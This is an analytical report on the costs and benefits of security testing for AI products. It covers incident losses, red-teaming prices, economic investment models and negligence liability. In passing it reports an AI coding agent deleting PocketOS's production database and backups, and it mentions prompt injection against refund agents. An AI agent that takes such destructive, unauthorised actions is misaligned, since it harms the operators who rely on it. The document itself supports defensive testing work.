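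Arup, a British engineering firm, lost $25.6 million when employees approved a transfer during a video call with deepfake copies of their colleagues. *The coverage gap*, by aicentral, lists this with the Air Canada and Wolf River cases as an AI output that created liability for the company deploying it. That is a mistake, because the criminals deployed the AI and Arup was their victim. Testing Arup's own AI would not have stopped the fraud, but requiring staff to confirm large transfers through a second channel could have.

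The same applies to the $893 million in AI-enabled fraud that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025, a figure that Infosecurity Magazine cites in its article on insurance. Excluding Arup, the only confirmed loss in the table is Air Canada's C$812.02.

### What companies say they have lost

Surveys produce much larger totals. EY, a consulting firm that advises companies on managing AI, surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries in August and September 2025 (EY, 2025). It found that 99% of their organisations had suffered financial losses from "AI-related risks" and 64% had lost more than $1 million. It put the average loss, "conservatively estimated", at $4.4 million. According to Insurance Journal, all the organisations had annual revenue above $1 billion and every respondent had some responsibility for AI.

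EY's $4.4 million figure happens to match IBM's average for a data breach in 2025, but the two cover largely different losses. GRC Report's *EY Finds Responsible AI Governance Is Paying Off for Business* lists the most common risks in EY's survey as breaking AI regulations (57%), setbacks to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk* reports that 52% of the 100 British companies in the sample named high energy use, which security testing would not reduce.

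The question was probably too broad to separate failures from the ordinary costs of using a new technology, since 99% of respondents reported a loss. Another EY page instead attributes the losses to "AI-related incidents", which sounds like accidents or attacks. A reader who sees only that page could easily assume that nearly every large company has had an expensive AI failure.

The executives may also have had trouble estimating their losses. Companies do not usually record AI losses separately, so a respondent has to decide which costs to include and how much of each to attribute to AI. In the same survey, only 12% of respondents matched the right controls to a set of AI risks. An executive who cannot say how to prevent a loss may still know what it cost, but the result gives some reason to doubt the estimates.

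Cybersecurity Dive reported EY's estimate that the respondents had lost $4.3 billion in total. This adds no new evidence, since multiplying the average loss by the number of organisations with losses gives almost the same figure. The survey shows that executives at large companies believe AI has cost them money, but it can't show how much they would have saved by testing.

### Why incident databases rarely record costs

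Public databases of AI incidents mostly record what happened and who was harmed, rather than how much money was lost. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page names the company as both the deployer and a victim, and describes the disruption. OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026) concerns Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler whom an AI Overview falsely identified as a sex offender. The entry mentions economic loss and a cancelled concert, but a researcher could not add those to a total.

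The databases depend heavily on news reports, which usually appear before anyone knows the cost. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is dated 27 April and lists "significant data loss", although PocketOS's founder announced the same day that the data had been recovered. Lawsuits take years, and many end in confidential settlements. A company that expects claims also has good reason not to publish an estimate of the harm it caused.

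Many failures never reach the databases. In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Huwyler (2025) sorted 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database received between May and November 2025. Misuse accounted for 81 of them, unreliable outputs for 36 and supply-chain problems for seven. The other six categories, which include biased decisions, gradual decline in a model's accuracy and privacy attacks such as model inversion, accounted for nine in total. Huwyler attributes the low counts for bias and declining accuracy to companies not disclosing internal failures.

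Attacks on companies' AI are probably missing for the same reason. About 126 organisations in IBM's study reported such an attack in one year, and the study covers a tiny fraction of the world's companies. Huwyler's categories can't fill the gap, because "misuse" combines prompt injection, which a developer can test for, with the making of deepfakes, which a victim such as Arup has no way to test for.

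Without cost data, it is also hard to tell whether AI failures are getting more expensive. Trout and colleagues think the worst failures are becoming more serious, and they compare the invented refund policy of 2022 with the wrongful-death suits of 2025. Those suits are claims, like Wolf River's, and the comparison is about the kind of harm, not its cost.

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers pool their records of AI incidents, as they already do for cyber claims through CyberAcuView. They also want governments to require disclosure of severe AI incidents and to set up a voluntary, anonymous reporting scheme like the one American aviation uses for safety problems. But they expect better records to help less than they do for fires or car crashes, because AI will change so fast that estimates based on past losses will always lag behind the risk.

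## What does security testing cost, and does it prevent losses?

Hiring a specialist to attack an AI product for between a week and a month costs roughly £5,000 to £32,000 at the rates British suppliers publish. Studying the safeguards of the most capable models costs hundreds of thousands. There is good evidence that tests find flaws, less evidence that companies then fix them, and very little evidence that tested companies lose less money.

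### What suppliers charge

Suppliers price manual red teaming by the day. *G Cloud 14* (2026), a supplier's rate card on the British government's online marketplace, lists AI penetration testing at £1,600 a day. The same supplier charges £1,200 for ordinary penetration testing, in which a specialist tries, with permission, to break into a client's network or software. The premium for AI is smaller in Razorthorn Security's *Cybersecurity Consulting & Testing Pricing Matrix* (2025), which lists AI red teaming at £1,000 to £1,350 a day and ordinary penetration testing at £900 to £1,150. Razorthorn charges the same for red teaming whether or not it involves AI. These are list prices, and large buyers can probably negotiate discounts.

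The number of days matters more than the rate. *G-Cloud 15 Pricing* (2026), another tariff on the marketplace, offers general security risk assessments lasting 5, 10 or 20 days. Applying those lengths to the testing rates gives these totals:

| Service | Day rate | 5 days | 10 days | 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General risk assessment | £975 | £4,875 | £9,750 | £19,500 |
| Ordinary penetration test | £900–1,200 | £4,500–6,000 | £9,000–12,000 | £18,000–24,000 |
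| AI red teaming or penetration test | £1,000–1,600 | £5,000–8,000 | £10,000–16,000 | £20,000–32,000 |

One contract within this range cost £10,100 and covered an ordinary test of a buyer's external infrastructure and two websites, according to Stotles' procurement notice *Black/Grey Box External Infrastructure & Web Application Penetration Test*. Testing a shop's refund agent might well take more days, because attacks on AI often work only some of the time and the tester has to repeat them.

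Work on the models themselves is much more expensive. DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024), a notice from Britain's technology ministry, records a contract worth £160,750, or about 100 days at £1,600. The ministry awarded it without competition because it judged that only one company could do the work, so the price may differ from a competitive one. Contracts Finder (2024), the government's procurement site, lists £293,151 for 12 weeks of cyber evaluation, safeguards analysis and advice from the security company Pattern Labs. The government raised the value by half, from £195,434, when it changed the contract's end date. Another Contracts Finder notice (2024) gives a range of £298,000 to £900,000 for a study of how attackers might defeat the safeguards on the most capable models. These contracts covered research as well as testing, so their prices are a more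 useful guide for a model provider than for a shop.

An automated test suite is expensive to build and cheap to rerun. Stotles' *aisi dsit offensive cyber capability and agent safeguards measurement* lists a £440,000 British government contract with the security company Gray Swan. Part of the money pays for scenarios that measure how easily attackers can get past AI agents' safeguards, and the rest pays for challenges that test how well models can hack. A company that adapts an existing suite avoids most of the building cost, but it still has to write scenarios for its own rules, such as refund limits.

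In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders only for the valid flaws they report. The total cost is hard to budget for because it depends on how many flaws there are. Staff also have to read every report, including the mistaken ones. Most bounties cover products already in use, so they are a poor substitute for testing before release.

In a certification audit, the auditor mainly checks whether a company follows a written standard, and might not try to attack its systems. When California's privacy regulator estimated the cost of its proposed audit rules, it assumed an external cybersecurity audit would cost $150 an hour for a company with annual sales of $100 million to $1 billion. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, called that rate low and calculated that raising pay rates by 30% would add over $1 billion to the estimated cost of the rules. The chamber represents businesses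 that would have to pay, but $150 an hour is $1,200 for an eight-hour day, which is near the bottom of the British range.

Some published compliance costs have little to do with testing. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that the European Union's AI Act could cost a small business up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. The figure came from a study by CEPS, another think tank, which objected to how it was used. CEPS (2021) explained that it had estimated the cost of a quality management system, meaning a company's documented procedures for designing and checking its products. Setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000 and maintaining it €71,400 a year, but only companies without one would pay the full amount.

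Beyond the tester's invoice, the buyer pays for engineers' time to give the tester access, answer questions, repair what the test finds and check the repairs. The comments CalChamber published also point out that the state's estimate left out overtime, which may be significant where existing staff take on the extra work. A delayed launch can cost more than any of this. If a shop expects its agent to save $20,000 a month, launching two weeks late costs about $10,000, nearly as much as a ten-day test at the lower AI rate.

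### From finding flaws to fixing them

Adversarial tests find flaws that ordinary use does not reveal, as the experiments with the mock shop and the simulated airline desk showed. A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the tester may have missed a flaw. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each attempt, a tester who tries it 100 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it succeed, and one who tries it 300 times has a 5% chance. The tester may also not think of the right attack. A buyer therefore needs to know what the tester tried and how often, as well as whether the product passed.

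The industry has no settled standard for what a thorough test includes. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and industry leaders which improvements to AI security would be most valuable. Writing specifications for rigorous red teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells red teaming and would benefit from such specifications. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias. The experts were judging the value of a shared standard, so their rankings are of little use for estimating a company's return on buying a test.

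The evidence on repairs is less complete. Gekker and colleagues note that an available fix can be delayed or never used because of cost, limited staff or the difficulty of integrating it into existing systems. Some suppliers also choose not to make a change, as ServiceNow did when it left its vulnerable feature on by default.

The most detailed repair records come from ordinary software. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) uses logs from 171 projects, in which developers recorded the defects they found and the time they spent on them. The median project found and fixed 95 defects. But the logs cover only defects that someone removed, so they can't be used to calculate what share of known flaws developers left in place.

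A security test is more likely to prevent losses if the company sets aside engineers' time for repairs before the test starts and pays the tester to retest afterwards. Retesting takes a few more days, but it is the most direct way to learn whether a repair stops the whole attack or only the version in the tester's report.

### Do tested companies lose less?

The evidence is weakest on whether testing prevents losses. California's regulator, the CPPA (2024), estimated that its audits and risk assessments would bring a benefit of about $2 billion in the first year, "assuming a 10% reduction in a subset of cybercrimes". That implies about $20 billion of losses from those crimes. If the true reduction were 2%, the benefit would be $400 million. The regulator called its estimate conservative, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumed 10%.

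Insurers are better placed to measure the effect because they can compare what clients say about their security with the claims those clients later make. These comparisons can still mislead. A company that pays for testing probably also has better engineers, tested backups and managers who take security seriously, and any of these could be the reason its losses are lower. Testing could also look useless or even harmful, because a company with an unusually risky product, or one that criminals have just attacked, has more reason to buy a test.

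A fair comparison would also have to be very large, because serious incidents are rare. Suppose 0.5% of untested companies suffer a costly attack on their AI each year, and testing halves that rate. A researcher would need about 9,400 tested companies and as many untested ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Measuring the money saved would take many more companies, since a few very large losses dominate the average.

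Results from ordinary security would apply only partly to AI systems. A control that blocks break-ins through remote-access services and fraudulent emails, where the attacks in At-Bay's insurance claims usually start, could cut a company's losses substantially without making its AI refund agent any safer.

For now, the case that AI testing reduces losses relies on particular incidents, such as PocketOS's outage. Examining an incident can identify a loss that a test would probably have prevented, but it doesn't give the average saving per test.

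### Does a late repair cost 100 times more?

Sellers of security tools have often argued for early testing by claiming that a flaw costs up to 100 times more to fix after release. Most versions of this claim go back to the software engineer Barry Boehm, whose 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* included curves showing that fixes cost more the later they are made. The data came from large systems built in the 1970s at IBM, GTE, Bell Labs and the defence contractor TRW.

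Boehm and Victor Basili qualified the claim in 2001. They put it first in their *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* but added "often" and said the ratio was nearer 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. McConnell's *An Ounce of Prevention* (2001) gave an even higher ratio, between 50 to 1 and 200 to 1, for mistakes in a product's requirements. That figure also came from Boehm, in a 1988 paper with Philip Papaccio.

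Another version of the claim credits the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", an internal training programme at IBM. *Rubric*, Laurent Bossavit's notes on the claim's history, traces this version to a textbook that cites course notes from 1981. He found no underlying study. If any project data exist, they date from 1981 or earlier.

The numbers also changed as writers repeated them. According to the textbook, a repair after release costs 60 to 100 times as much as one made during design. Bossavit's companion note, also called *Rubric*, quotes a 2006 article that attributes a ratio of only four or five for this comparison to the same institute. A blog post by Synopsys, a software company that sold security-testing tools, cites the institute as claiming that a repair during the testing phase costs 15 times as much.

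Menzies and colleagues found that nearly every citation of the effect led back to Boehm's book or related work. They also checked a table in a NASA paper that presented nine figures as coming from studies of the effect. Only one figure was backed by real project data, and four were invented examples.

Their own test used 47,376 defect records from projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. Developers recorded when each defect arose, when they removed it and how long that took. The researchers divided the working time for each task by the number of defects it removed, to include the time spent in meetings and running tests.

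| When the defect arose | Median minutes, earliest check | Median minutes, system test | Highest median at any stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 11 | 15 |
| Planning | 8 | – | 24 |
| Requirements | 13 | 24 | 33 |
| Design | 11 | 13 | 17 |
| Coding | 10 | 13 | 16 |

The threefold increase for planning defects was the only one that was both statistically significant and more than trivial. Even among the slowest tenth of repairs, the increase was far below a hundredfold.

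Menzies and colleagues did not measure repairs after release, however, because their data stop at delivery. They argue that this matters little, since Boehm's curves already rise steeply before delivery and their data show no such rise. That is a good reason to doubt the curves, but repairs could still cost much more once customers are using a product. In a 1995 report, the telecoms company Nortel found that repairs in the field cost far more than repairs during system testing. Participants from Toshiba and IBM at a later workshop gave ratios of 137 and 117 for large projects, but did not provide their data.

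The sample is also unusual because the projects were mostly small, with a median length of 61 days, and all used a disciplined development method. The method came from the Software Engineering Institute, which employed two of the four authors. Teams that choose such a method may catch problems before they spread. The researchers reply that the method mostly improves record-keeping and could not have eliminated a hundredfold effect. Their results show that late repairs are not always expensive, which rules out 100 as a general multiplier.

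The financial argument for testing does not depend on the multiplier, which applies to the cost of a repair. Most of the money at stake in a security failure is the cost of the incident. In the Instagram case, for example, the avoidable cost was the clean-up, not the repair. A company that multiplies its repair bill by 100 and then adds the cost of a breach may also count some costs twice, because the higher ratios may already include emergency work after a failure.

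### When the fault is in someone else's model

Studies of ordinary software generally assume that the team that finds a defect can fix it. A business that finds a weakness in its AI agent often can't fix it, because the weakness is in another company's model. It can report the problem and wait for a fix, switch models, or limit what the agent can do.

Timing matters most for the last of these. Before launch, removing the agent's power to issue refunds above $100 may take an afternoon. A year later, the shop may have cut its support team and promised customers instant refunds, so the same change would mean hiring people and breaking that promise. The agent's permissions are part of the product's basic design, and Boehm also thought it was worth working on basic design early. Menzies and colleagues described a million-line missile-defence system in which the cost of repairs rose only slowly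 over time. Boehm credited this to the developers dealing with the riskiest design decisions first.

Some model testing is also wasteful because it is duplicated. Three providers' models account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Thousands of deployers could each pay to find the same weakness, which only the provider can fix. It would be cheaper overall for the provider to test the model once and for each deployer to focus on its own connections, credentials and limits.

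Late repairs can be expensive for the provider. Retraining a model may change its behaviour in other ways, so the provider and customers who built products on the old version have to test it again. A provider cannot recall copies of a model it has released for anyone to download.

### How quickly a test goes out of date

A test describes a product as it was when tested. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks" because the model, the surrounding software and users' behaviour change. Their paper concerns the developers of the most capable models, but these causes also apply to a shop's AI agent.

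Chen and colleagues found that even changing the agent framework can make attacks succeed more or less often. A new connection to the shop's email could also give an attacker a route that did not exist during the test.

Attackers can also make a test result obsolete even when the product hasn't changed. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own is doubling about every four months, and that new vulnerabilities develop on a similar timescale. The two papers share several authors, some of whom work for organisations that audit or insure AI, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

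Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and treat it as expired when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep assessments with reviews after major changes and constant automated monitoring. A shop, for example, might buy one ten-day test a year and a two-day retest after each of six significant changes. At £1,600 a day, this testing would cost £35,200 a year, compared with £16,000 for the ten-day test alone. Repeating the full test every four months would cost £48,000 a year.

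Most deployers cannot afford constant human testing. DSIT's *AI Specific Attacks and Safeguards* (2024) records a contract of about £460,000 for up to nine months of research into new attacks and defences, or roughly £51,000 a month. PublicTechnology reports that, under what appears to be the same contract, the supplier delivers new material continuously and meets the government's researchers every week.

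An automated test suite can run after every update for little more than the cost of computing and someone to read the results. But it repeats attacks its builders already knew about, so a steady run of passes may mean only that the suite is out of date. Keeping it useful means paying people to find new attacks and add them.

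## How much testing is worth paying for?

A buyer can work out whether a test is worth its price from four numbers: the chance of a breach in a year, the average cost of a breach, the share of the risk that the test removes, and the full cost of testing and repairs. The answer can change from a clear yes to a clear no depending on which published loss figure the buyer uses.

### A worked example

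Suppose a company faces a 5% chance each year that someone will breach it through its new AI agent. A test and the repairs that follow would cost $50,000 and cut that chance by 30%, to 3.5%. These assumptions are illustrative, and the 30% is close to a guess because there is little evidence on how much testing reduces losses. For the cost of a breach, the company uses IBM's average of $4.99 million.

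1. The expected loss without the test is 5% of $4.99 million, or $249,500 a year.
2. The test reduces that by 30%, which is worth $74,850 a year.
3. After paying $50,000 for the test and repairs, the company is $24,850 better off.

Other averages give very different results:

| Average used | Cost of a breach | Yearly benefit of the test | Benefit minus $50,000 | Cut in risk needed to break even |
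|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetDiligence, revenue under $2 billion | $264,000 | $3,960 | –$46,040 | impossible |
| IBM | $4.99 million | $74,850 | $24,850 | 20% |
| NetDiligence, revenue of $2 billion or more | $10.3 million | $154,500 | $104,500 | 10% |
| Cyentia Institute | $14 million | $210,000 | $160,000 | 7% |

The smaller companies in NetDiligence's data have an expected loss of only $13,200 a year, so a $50,000 test would be a waste of money even if it removed the whole risk. They could justify spending $3,960, less than the price of five days of AI red teaming on the British rate cards.

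The 5% and the 30% have to refer to the same breaches. If the 5% covered every kind of breach and only a fifth of them came through the AI agent, a test that cut that fifth by 30% would be worth $14,970 a year, not $74,850. A buyer can easily mismatch the two figures by taking the probability of a breach from general cyber insurance data.

The benefit also has to last long enough to cover the cost of the test. At $74,850 a year, a $50,000 test takes about eight months to pay for itself. If a new version of the model makes the results worthless after four months, the company has gained only about $25,000.

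### The average is the least certain number

An expected loss has to be based on the average loss, which includes the few very large breaches. Using Verizon's median loss instead, which is $283,000 for companies with revenue above $250 million, puts the test's yearly benefit at only $4,245, which is too low.

Verizon does not publish its exact average, which is in the seven figures. The test would be worth $15,000 a year if the average were $1 million, and nearly $150,000 if it were just under $10 million. The price of the test falls inside that range, so even nearly 25,000 insurance claims do not show whether it is worth buying.

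The uncertainty comes from the largest losses. Suppose the smallest possible loss is $10,000 and the tail index is 0.5, which means a very heavy tail. The median is then $40,000, while the average depends on the most the company thinks it could lose:

| Largest possible loss | Average loss | Yearly benefit of the test |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $622,000 | $9,300 |
| $100 million | $1.99 million | $29,900 |
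| $1 billion | $6.3 million | $94,700 |

Only a company that could lose far more than $100 million should buy this test, and it probably can't learn from its own records whether it could. Franco, Künzler and colleagues (2023), in *RCVaR*, warn that past data represent rare, very costly events badly. They discuss a popular alternative to the average called cyber value at risk, the sum that losses will not exceed with a given probability. This measure would not help here, because if the yearly chance of a breach is 5%, the value at risk at 95% probability is zero.

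A cautious buyer can divide the price of the test by the expected loss to find how much of the risk the test must remove to break even. The last column of the first table shows this figure. With IBM's average, it is a fifth. An engineer who knows the product may be able to judge whether a fifth is plausible, even if they can't say whether the test would remove 25% or 35% of the risk.

The buyer can do the same for the other inputs. With a 30% cut and IBM's average breach cost, the test pays if the yearly chance of a breach is above 3.3%. With a 30% cut and a 5% chance, it pays if the average breach costs more than $3.33 million. The buyer needs a better estimate only if the answer changes within the range of plausible values. In that case, the buyer could start with a few days' testing of the agent's most dangerous permissions, such as paying refunds, and use the findings to decide whether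 to pay for more.

All of this assumes that a company is indifferent between losing $50,000 for certain and a 5% chance of losing $1 million. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $1 million has good reason to pay more for testing than it expects to save.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

The example involves one test at one price, but companies also have to decide how much testing to buy. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents the best-known model of that decision, and the model applies to security spending of any kind.

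In the model, *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds against the company's existing defences. *L* is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks, so the expected loss is *vL*. If the company spends a further *z* dollars on security, the chance that an attack succeeds falls from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), which Gordon and Loeb call the security breach probability function. The net benefit of the spending is:

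[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

The company should keep spending until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

The model assumes that extra spending always lowers the chance of a breach, that each dollar achieves less than the one before, and that no amount of money brings the chance to zero. Gordon and Loeb worked out the best level of spending for two classes of function that behave this way:

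- Class I: *S* = *v* / (α*z* + 1)^β
- Class II: *S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1)

The constants α and β describe how effective the spending is. Whatever their values (β must be at least 1), the best level of spending is less than 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss. In the worked example with IBM's average, that limit is about $92,000 a year.

The 37% is an upper limit, and the best amount to spend is often much lower. For class I functions with β equal to 1, it never exceeds 25% of the expected loss, or about $62,000 here. The percentage applies to the expected loss, not the cost of a breach. A buyer who took 37% of the $4.99 million breach cost would budget $1.8 million, twenty times the limit.

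A company needs to know the shape of the function to get a budget from the model. Suppose, as before, that the first $50,000 cuts the risk by 30%. A class I function with β equal to 1 then gives a best budget of about $54,000, and a class II function gives about $81,000. The two functions have the same effect for the first $50,000 and differ only in the effect of spending beyond that, which no one has measured for AI testing.

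The model also suggests that the most vulnerable system is not always the best one to spend money on. In one of Gordon and Loeb's class II examples, with *L* at $400,000, extra spending is worthwhile only if an attack's chance of success is between about 10% and 70%. Above that, protection costs more than it saves. An AI agent might be in this position if most prompt injections against it succeed. The company might do better to stop the agent from issuing refunds, which would reduce the loss from a successful attack instead of the chance of one. The model doesn't include that option because the loss in it is fixed.

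Gordon and Loeb acknowledge other limits. They assume no fixed costs, but a tester has to learn how a product works before finding anything. A fixed cost of $10,000 would raise the best total by about 4% of the expected loss in the worked example, and a large enough one would make any testing not worth paying for. They also exclude catastrophic losses, attackers who adapt to better defences, and harm to anyone but the company.

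### Counterexamples to the 37% limit

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for every function that meets their assumptions. It does not. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, started from a function in which a large enough budget, *b*, removes the risk completely:

*S* = *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k*

When *k* is just above 2, the best level of spending can come close to 50% of the expected loss. In the worked example, the company would spend almost $125,000 to cut its risk by about three-quarters. This function lets risk reach zero, which the original assumptions don't allow, but Willemson showed that a slight change to its tail satisfies all of them without changing the result.

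Willemson then dropped a technical smoothness requirement on the curve, which allows *k* to fall towards 1. Each dollar then removes nearly the same amount of risk until none is left, and the best level of spending can approach 100% of the expected loss. A company that spends this much gains almost nothing, so the result is a weak argument for enormous security budgets. In a later paper, *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson argued that the original model also lacked a necessary condition on how the remaining risk depends on the initial risk.

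According to Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Baryshnikov and Lelarge later proved independently that the 37% rule holds whenever *S* is log-convex. Log-convexity means that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Willemson's function fails this condition because the last dollars before *b* remove a very large percentage of the remaining risk.

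AI testing could fit either pattern. If testers find the easiest and most dangerous flaws first, each day of testing probably removes a smaller percentage of the risk than the day before, and the rule holds. The rule can fail if an agent has ten routes to an unauthorised refund and attackers will patiently try them all, because closing the first nine achieves very little and closing the tenth removes nearly all the risk. The 37% figure is a reasonable check on a budget that looks too large, but it does not apply in every case.

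In models of software development, finding faults can take a much larger share of spending. Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, simulated teams of human developers and AI agents in 432 scenarios. In the cheapest teams, 61% of the spending on agents went to finding bugs, because bugs that reached customers were the largest cost. This does not contradict Gordon and Loeb, because the 61% is a share of a development budget rather than of an expected loss, and it covers every kind of bug.

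### Attackers who respond

When an attack becomes harder, a criminal may try more often or give up. Ebel and Mitra add such an attacker to the Gordon–Loeb model. The attacker can make any number of attempts, each with the same cost and chance of success, and chooses the number that maximizes expected profit.

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 times the cost of one attempt. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the attacker does best by planning about 22 attempts, which gives a 91% chance of getting in. If the company cuts the chance per attempt to 2%, the attacker plans about 35 attempts and still has a 51% chance. Reducing the chance per attempt by 80% has therefore cut the risk of a breach by less than half. But once the chance per attempt falls below about 1%, attacking no longer pays, so a rational attacker stops.

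Because of this threshold, a large improvement may be very good value even when a small one is poor value. Ebel and Mitra find that the best level of spending is generally well above what Gordon and Loeb's model recommends, and that it can jump as the system's initial vulnerability changes. But the company needs to know what a breach is worth to the attacker, and attackers differ. Someone who attacks for amusement or on behalf of a government may continue even when attacking is unprofitable.

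Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, apply similar reasoning to AI systems that a company repeatedly tests and repairs. They first prove that repeated testing can eventually deal with every possible attack if the number of attacks is finite, each unresolved attack keeps some minimum chance of discovery, engineers fix what testers find, and later updates do not undo the fixes.

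Finding and blocking every attack may take a very long time. Suppose there are 100 possible attacks and each round of testing tries one at random. If each repair blocks only the attack that was found, blocking them all takes an average of 519 rounds. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair blocks a whole family, it takes about 29. Repairing the underlying weakness therefore greatly reduces the testing needed. If new features keep adding attacks, testing can eventually block each one, but they may never all be blocked at the same time.

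In the model in the second half of the paper, a company first decides how much to spend on finding flaws and how much on recovering quickly after a breach. The attacker sees these decisions and chooses how hard to search. Both sides then race to find the same flaw. If the attacker finds it first, the company's loss grows until the company has repaired the damage. The attacker does not search if the company's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate reaches a threshold. The threshold rises with the value of a breach to the attacker and falls as searching becomes more expensive.

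In Majumdar and Chavan's illustrative units, a company that buys no extra protection has a 50% chance of a breach and an expected loss of 4. In one of their examples, extra discovery costs 1.5 a unit and faster repair costs 2. The table applies their formulas to that case:

| Plan | Extra spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing extra | 0 | 50% | 4.00 | 4.00 |
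| Cheapest plan overall | 1.40 | 33% | 1.63 | 3.03 |
| Deter all attacks | 3.43 | 0% | 0 | 3.43 |

The company does best by accepting a one-in-three chance of a breach, because deterring every attack would cost more than it saves. If extra discovery cost 1 or less, deterring every attack would be better.

Only about a tenth of the extra spending in the cheapest plan goes to finding flaws, and the rest pays for faster repair. This split depends heavily on the assumption that a breach does more damage the longer it lasts. That is reasonable for an intruder who keeps issuing small refunds, but not for a theft of customer records, because the data stay stolen however quickly the company fixes the flaw. The model therefore probably underweights testing before release for products that hold sensitive data.

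Automated testing and human red teaming are also interchangeable in the model, so the company buys whichever finds flaws more cheaply. Yet Majumdar and Chavan note that each method has blind spots. They did not calibrate their numbers to real attacks, so a company can use the model to think about how to divide a budget, but not to determine how large the budget should be.

The timing of spending also matters. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) allows for attacks that come in bursts, as they often do after someone discovers a new weakness, and for defences that lose value as technology changes. In the paper's simulations, a company that increases its spending when attacks begin does significantly better than one that fixes its budget in advance. A company could apply this result by keeping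 part of its testing budget for the weeks after a new type of attack appears.

### Losses that fall on other people

The calculation so far includes only the company's own losses. In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers warned that companies may rationally spend too little on security because attacks also harm others.

Suppose a breach would cost a company $2 million and would cost its customers and other outsiders $3 million. The chance of a breach and the test's effect and price are the same as before.

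| Whose losses count | Cost of a breach | Yearly benefit of the test | Benefit minus $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's only | $2 million | $30,000 | –$20,000 |
| Everyone's | $5 million | $75,000 | $25,000 |

If the company cares only about its own money, it should refuse the test, even though the test would save society as a whole more than it costs. Even careful, well-informed managers could make this choice.

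The outsiders would gain $45,000 a year from the test, so they could offer the company the missing $20,000 and still come out ahead. But if there are 10,000 of them, each gains only $4.50 a year, too little to be worth negotiating over. They also cannot easily check whether the company did the test properly. In a model from the Bank of Canada paper *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024), companies underinvest in security when clients cannot observe their spending, even though the companies can try to signal it.

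A company's security also depends on its suppliers and partners. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies this problem using airlines that can screen their own passengers' bags but also accept bags from other airlines. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of a $1,000 loss from its own bags, and a partner that doesn't screen exposes it to a 20% chance of the same loss. Screening costs $95, which is worth paying if the partner also screens, because it prevents an expected loss of $100. If the partner doesn't screen, the benefit falls to $80, less than the cost, because the partner's bags may cause the loss anyway.

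There are therefore two stable outcomes. If both airlines screen, each pays $95. If neither does, each has an expected loss of $280, but neither can improve its position by acting alone. In the published version of the paper (2003), Kunreuther and Heal add that in some situations the incentive to invest falls towards zero as the number of unprotected companies grows.

The same logic applies to a shop whose AI agent connects to an untested product from a supplier, but the effect may be small. If the supplier has a 5% yearly chance of causing an equally bad breach, the $74,850 benefit of the shop's own test in the original example falls to about $71,100. The test would still pay for itself unless the supplier's chance exceeded 33%. The larger problem is probably that the supplier decides how much to test without considering the shop's losses.

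Security can also benefit a company more than it benefits society. When customers leave after a breach, a competitor gains their business, so society loses less than the company does. Visible security can also send criminals to an easier target. Hidden security can protect others as well as the buyer. Kunreuther and Heal cite research on LoJack, a concealed car-tracking device whose benefits to society greatly exceeded its benefits to the buyer, because thieves could not tell which cars had one.

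Harm to outsiders from the most capable models could far exceed anything their developers could lose. Gordon and Loeb say their economic model is not meant for catastrophic losses, so these developers cannot use its 37% limit to justify a small testing budget.

The Bank of Canada model includes two remedies. A regulator can set a minimum level of security, or the law can move losses from clients to companies. In the $5 million example, the law would need to make the company compensate outsiders for about 44% of their losses. The company would then bear $3.33 million of the total, which is enough for the test to pay for itself.

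## Can skipping security tests make a company liable?

A company that skips a security test may have to pay for the harm that follows, but not merely because it skipped the test. In a negligence claim, the victim must prove that a reasonable company would have run the test and that running it would have prevented the harm. Under the European Union's product liability rules, the victim must prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, regardless of how much testing the company did.

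Either kind of claim can move losses from outsiders to the company, which gives it more reason to buy a test.

### What a victim has to prove

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone else. The details differ between countries and between American states, but a claimant generally has to prove four things:

1. Duty: the company owed the claimant reasonable care.
2. Breach: it took less care than a reasonable company would have taken.
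3. Causation: its lack of care caused the harm, and harm of that kind was foreseeable.
4. Damage: the claimant suffered a loss that the law compensates.

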